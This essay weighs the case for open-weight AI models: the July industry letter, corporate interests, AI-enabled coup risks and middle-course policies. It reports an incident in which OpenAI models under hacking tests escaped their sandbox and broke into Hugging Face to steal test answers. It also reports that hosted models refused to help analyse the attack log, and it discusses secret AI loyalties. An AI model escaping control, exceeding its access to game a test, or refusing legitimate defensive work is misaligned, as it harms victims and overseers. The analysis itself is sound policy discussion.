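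Alexander has also become neutral about open weights. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, from August 2026, explains that the 2015 objection assumed AI would be an algorithm anyone could build on. Training turned out to need so much computing power that most people with the weights can use a model but not build a better one. This makes Dr. Amoral less dangerous, but it also gives the owner of a copy less power than OpenAI's founders had hoped.

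Alexander expects governments to ban open weights eventually, after criminals have used them to do serious damage, and would rather wait for that than campaign for a ban now. Alexander reasons that AI will make attacks twice as effective before it makes them 1,000 times as effective, and that governments will react to the earlier, weaker attacks. A government could then stop new releases, but it could not recall the model that did the damage, so waiting is safe only if that model can't cause a catastrophe.

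### What the July letter argues

The industry letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which Microsoft hosts, is the best-known recent statement of the case for open weights. Its signatories oppose bans and "premature restrictions". They don't ask any company to publish its strongest model, and OpenAI and Google, which both signed, don't publish theirs. So even if every claim in the letter is right, it supports letting developers publish weights, which is much less than giving everyone a copy of the best model.

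The signatories first argue that open-weight models widen access, because start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on them without training their own or paying top prices for routine tasks. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that some machines, such as search-and-rescue drones, need a model on board because they cannot wait for a distant server to respond. This is true, but a drone can only carry a small model, so this is not a reason to publish the largest ones.

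The claim about competition is stronger. Anyone with enough hardware can host an open-weight model, and the 22 services that run Kimi K3.1 Pro have to compete on price and reliability. The signatories also expect more competition in chips, cloud services and applications. Brookings warns that a few closed providers could otherwise influence regulation to keep newcomers out. But competition between hosts doesn't create more developers, and Moonshot AI can still demand a share of the larger hosts' revenue.

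Customers also gain control, because they can keep their data, adapt the model and move to another host without changing models. This can matter a lot, as it did in June when Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable in a single evening. AI Frontiers compares dependence on a few companies to feudalism, with businesses and public agencies renting their "digital plows" from them.

Another claim is that outsiders can examine open-weight models, find their flaws and develop safeguards. Much of the research on whether safeguards survive retraining would be impossible without public weights. AI Frontiers points out that a buyer can also test a model for hidden faults before relying on it. But the signatories' comparison with open-source software is imperfect, because finding a flaw in a model doesn't fix the copies people already have. Outsiders can also test closed models, but the developer decides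 how much they see.

The signatories also call a small number of closed models "single points of failure". Open weights protect users if a provider shuts down or a government orders it to, but they protect much less against a flaw in the model, because every copy shares it. Using several different models would protect users better than having many copies of one.

Their remaining claim is that defenders need AI as capable as the attackers'. The attack on Hugging Face that month is the best test of this claim so far.

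### Who stands to gain?

In *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, Constantin (2026) counted 25 original signatories. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. Anthropic did not sign, and Amodei replied that the company had never advocated a ban but wanted safety tests for all sufficiently capable models.

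Axios observes that a company's business model helps predict its position. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models. *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (吕, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Nvidia plans to spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models and the developers around them. 吕 suggests that this spending would help make Nvidia's hardware the industry standard, that Microsoft wants a hedge against depending on OpenAI, and that Meta uses free models to undercut its rivals' subscriptions. Investors such as Andreessen Horowitz back start-ups that could never afford to train a large model.

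The companies that sell closed models have at least as much at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and good free models could force them to cut prices. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that David Sacks accused the leading closed laboratories, "already a duopoly" by revenue, of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors.

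These interests don't explain every signature. OpenAI signed although it mostly sells closed models, and signatories such as EleutherAI and the Linux Foundation have less obvious financial interests. But *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (Scott, 2026) reasonably objects that seemingly opposed industry letters lead to the same future. If the government did everything requested in the July letter, roughly the same companies would still own the chips and data centres.

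### The attack on Hugging Face

The models that escaped from OpenAI's hacking test in July 2026 included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype. OpenAI (2026) had reduced the models' refusals and, to measure their full ability, switched off the filters it uses for customers. The test environment had no direct internet access and could only fetch software packages through an internal server.

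The models found an unknown flaw in that server's software and moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, broke in using stolen credentials and more unknown flaws, and took the answers from its production database. The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July and involved about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

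Hugging Face's monitoring system, which used a language model to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion. Staff closed the way in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. They also tried to use hosted AI models to analyse the log of the attacker's actions. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safeguards blocked these requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on its own hardware, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

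In a later report, which Brookings quotes, the company named the hosted models as Claude Opus and Fable. They "refused a large part of that work" because their safeguards treated studying an attack like launching one. Hugging Face used a version of GLM-5.2 that Nvidia had quantised.

Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, describes an American model attacking an American company, with a Chinese model helping the defence. This is broadly right, but Hugging Face credits the Chinese model, GLM-5.2, with investigating the attack, not detecting it. The investigation helped the defence by showing which credentials the attacker had touched.

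Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, but wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. OpenAI afterwards admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme. Earlier admission would have helped, but Hugging Face would still have had to send an outside company a log that referred to its stolen credentials. It kept that data on its own systems by using GLM-5.2.

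The signatories' claim about defence therefore holds up well here, at least for an organisation with good staff and hardware. One commenter on the disclosure reckoned that GLM-5.2 runs on four DGX Sparks, which would have cost about $16,000 at launch. Many small companies could afford that, but fewer employ somebody who could use the model to investigate an attack.

The attack also shows that closed models can cause harm outside the company that built them, even when nobody has stolen the weights or got around the customer filters. OpenAI writes that its security team discovered the unusual activity internally. Forlini cites a Reuters report that employees began to see signs of the escape only on 18 and 19 July, after Hugging Face had gone public. Both accounts could be true, but if Reuters is right, OpenAI learned of the problem with its secret model later than the victim did. OpenAI was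 then able to deactivate and encrypt the prototype, which would have been impossible if it had published the weights.

### Could a small group use AI to seize power?

Control of AI could also bring political power. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider future AI that beats the best human experts at strategic planning, weapons development and hacking. According to an online summary with the same title, even dictators today need soldiers to fight and civil servants to carry out orders, and either can refuse. A leader with enough capable AI systems might no longer need them.

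Davidson and colleagues identify three dangers. Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal only to themselves, someone could give AI systems secret loyalties that are hard to detect, or a few people could have exclusive access to abilities that make a coup possible. They think the most likely plotters are heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

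Publishing weights would mainly help against exclusive access. It would also let outsiders search a model for secret loyalties, though they might not find them. It wouldn't stop leaders from building a loyal workforce, since a general could download a model and fine-tune it to obey only them. And if developers publish only older models, a small group inside a company or government could still have exclusive access to the newest one for months.

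The remedies Davidson and colleagues propose don't require everyone to have a copy. They want AI projects to adopt rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share the strongest ones with several parties. They also want governments to oversee the projects and buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. A parliament or a court with access to the same model as the president could check the president more effectively than millions of citizens with a weaker model.

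Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine describe a slower danger in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). The title refers to the "resource curse", the tendency of some oil-rich governments to neglect their citizens because their revenue comes from oil rather than from people's work. If AI did most of the work, governments and companies would have a similar reason to stop investing in people. According to the notes to 80,000 Hours' *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, democracies flourished after the Industrial Revolution because countries needed educated, empowered citizens to stay competitive. Advanced AI could reverse this.

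The outcome is not automatic, since Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, largely because it had strong institutions before the oil. Drago and Laine see putting AI in ordinary people's hands as part of the answer, but a copy may not give people much bargaining power. Workers have bargaining power because employers need them. If an employer can run the same model, a worker's copy is no reason to hire the worker. The copy could still be valuable by helping the worker start a business or do without an expensive service, but this would give them more independence rather than more influence.

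### Do copies spread power when chips are scarce?

How much someone can do with a copy of a model depends on their hardware. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's chips could have held about 80,000 copies of Kimi K3, while a private buyer would have needed about half a million dollars' worth of chips to hold one. Even a model's developer, which can copy the weights as often as it likes, can have too few chips to run them. Yicai, which published 吕's article, reported on 19 July that Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot, had stopped taking new consumer subscriptions because it lacked computing power.

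Unequal computing power matters most in tasks where adding more keeps improving the results. A company that runs thousands of agents to look for software flaws will probably find many that one agent misses. Altman's idea that many good AIs would restrain the bad ones therefore depends less on how many people have a copy than on who owns the chips. If a few companies own most of the chips, those companies provide most of the collective defence.

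Other jobs need only modest hardware. Hugging Face needed to analyse one log, and a larger data centre would not have made the result much better. The same is true for a lawyer checking a contract or a journalist searching leaked documents. If they have a private copy, nobody can read or refuse their requests, or cut off their access.

People without the hardware can rent it, but then they depend on a host again. They can at least choose among many hosts in several countries, and a government would find it harder to shut down all of those hosts than to send one letter to Anthropic.

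Another difficulty is that future models may not be shared. AI Frontiers concedes that if progress keeps depending on scale, only a few well-funded companies will be able to develop the best models. The companies that give them away may be those with profitable businesses elsewhere, and they may do it only for a time. In 2025, Meta suggested that it might keep its future "superintelligence" models closed. If Moonshot and its competitors also closed their future models, everyone could keep K3, but it would soon be out of date.

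Alexander's essay presents the choice as between "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs". A yeoman was a farmer who owned land, but owning a copy of a model's weights is closer to owning a plough. Most people would still have to rent the computers needed to run the model, as a farmer without land has to rent a field.

### Middle courses

Governments and developers have options between publishing everything at once and leaving access entirely to a few companies. The table compares four of them.

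| Course | Who gets the newest model | Who could cut off a user | Hardware the user needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publishing weights after a delay | The developer and its customers | Nobody, once the user has a copy | A cluster for the largest models, or a host |
| Hosted access as a public service | Everyone, if the service can license it | The public body, or the model's developer | None |
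| Public computing power | Nobody new | The body that allocates it | None |
| Early access for defenders | Selected organisations | The developer or its government | None |

AI Frontiers describes a loose form of delay as an "unspoken consensus" among American companies in 2025. They published weaker models and kept their best ones closed. OpenAI, for instance, released GPT-OSS two days before the stronger GPT-5. A deliberate delay would give defenders time to repair software before everyone could use the model to attack it, and users would eventually get a copy that nobody could withdraw. But whoever controls the newest model would have an advantage over everyone else during the delay. A fixed date may also arrive before defenders are ready, especially in biology, so it would be safer to wait until they had finished specific preparations. And one developer's delay achieves little if another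 publishes an equally capable model first.

A public service would do more for people without hardware. A government could pay for an account for every citizen, as it pays for libraries, and give people a right to appeal if they lost access. The service could keep filters and repair them for everyone at once. But the state could also read requests or cut off its critics, and heads of state are among the people Davidson and colleagues worry about. Using several independent providers would reduce this danger. Running open-weight models would also help, because another organisation could continue the service if the government closed it.

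Public computing power deals most directly with the shortage of chips. The July letter's signatories asked for more of it for start-ups and researchers, along with shared datasets and testing tools. Switzerland has gone further. Its public universities trained an open model, Apertus, on a national supercomputer and released it in 2025. Such a programme lets people outside the large companies run, study and retrain models. But a committee has to decide who gets time on the machines, and competing with the leading developers would take enormous sums. At $25,000 a chip, $1 billion would buy 40,000 H100s, about 2% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Much of the money would also go to Nvidia and the cloud companies that signed the letter.

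Early access for defenders has produced the clearest results so far. Mozilla's Firefox team found 271 flaws with Claude Mythos Preview and later fixed them, according to Scientific American. TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* reported that Anthropic had extended access to hundreds of organisations in 15 countries by June. Everyone who uses Firefox benefits from the fixes without needing access to the model, which is also kept from attackers.

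Under trusted access, the developer has to know in advance who will need help. OpenAI gave trusted access to Hugging Face, which hosts most of the world's open-weight models, only after the attack. An order can also cut off approved defenders overnight, as happened in June. Scientific American warns that such orders could push companies, especially those outside the United States, towards weaker tools or Chinese models.
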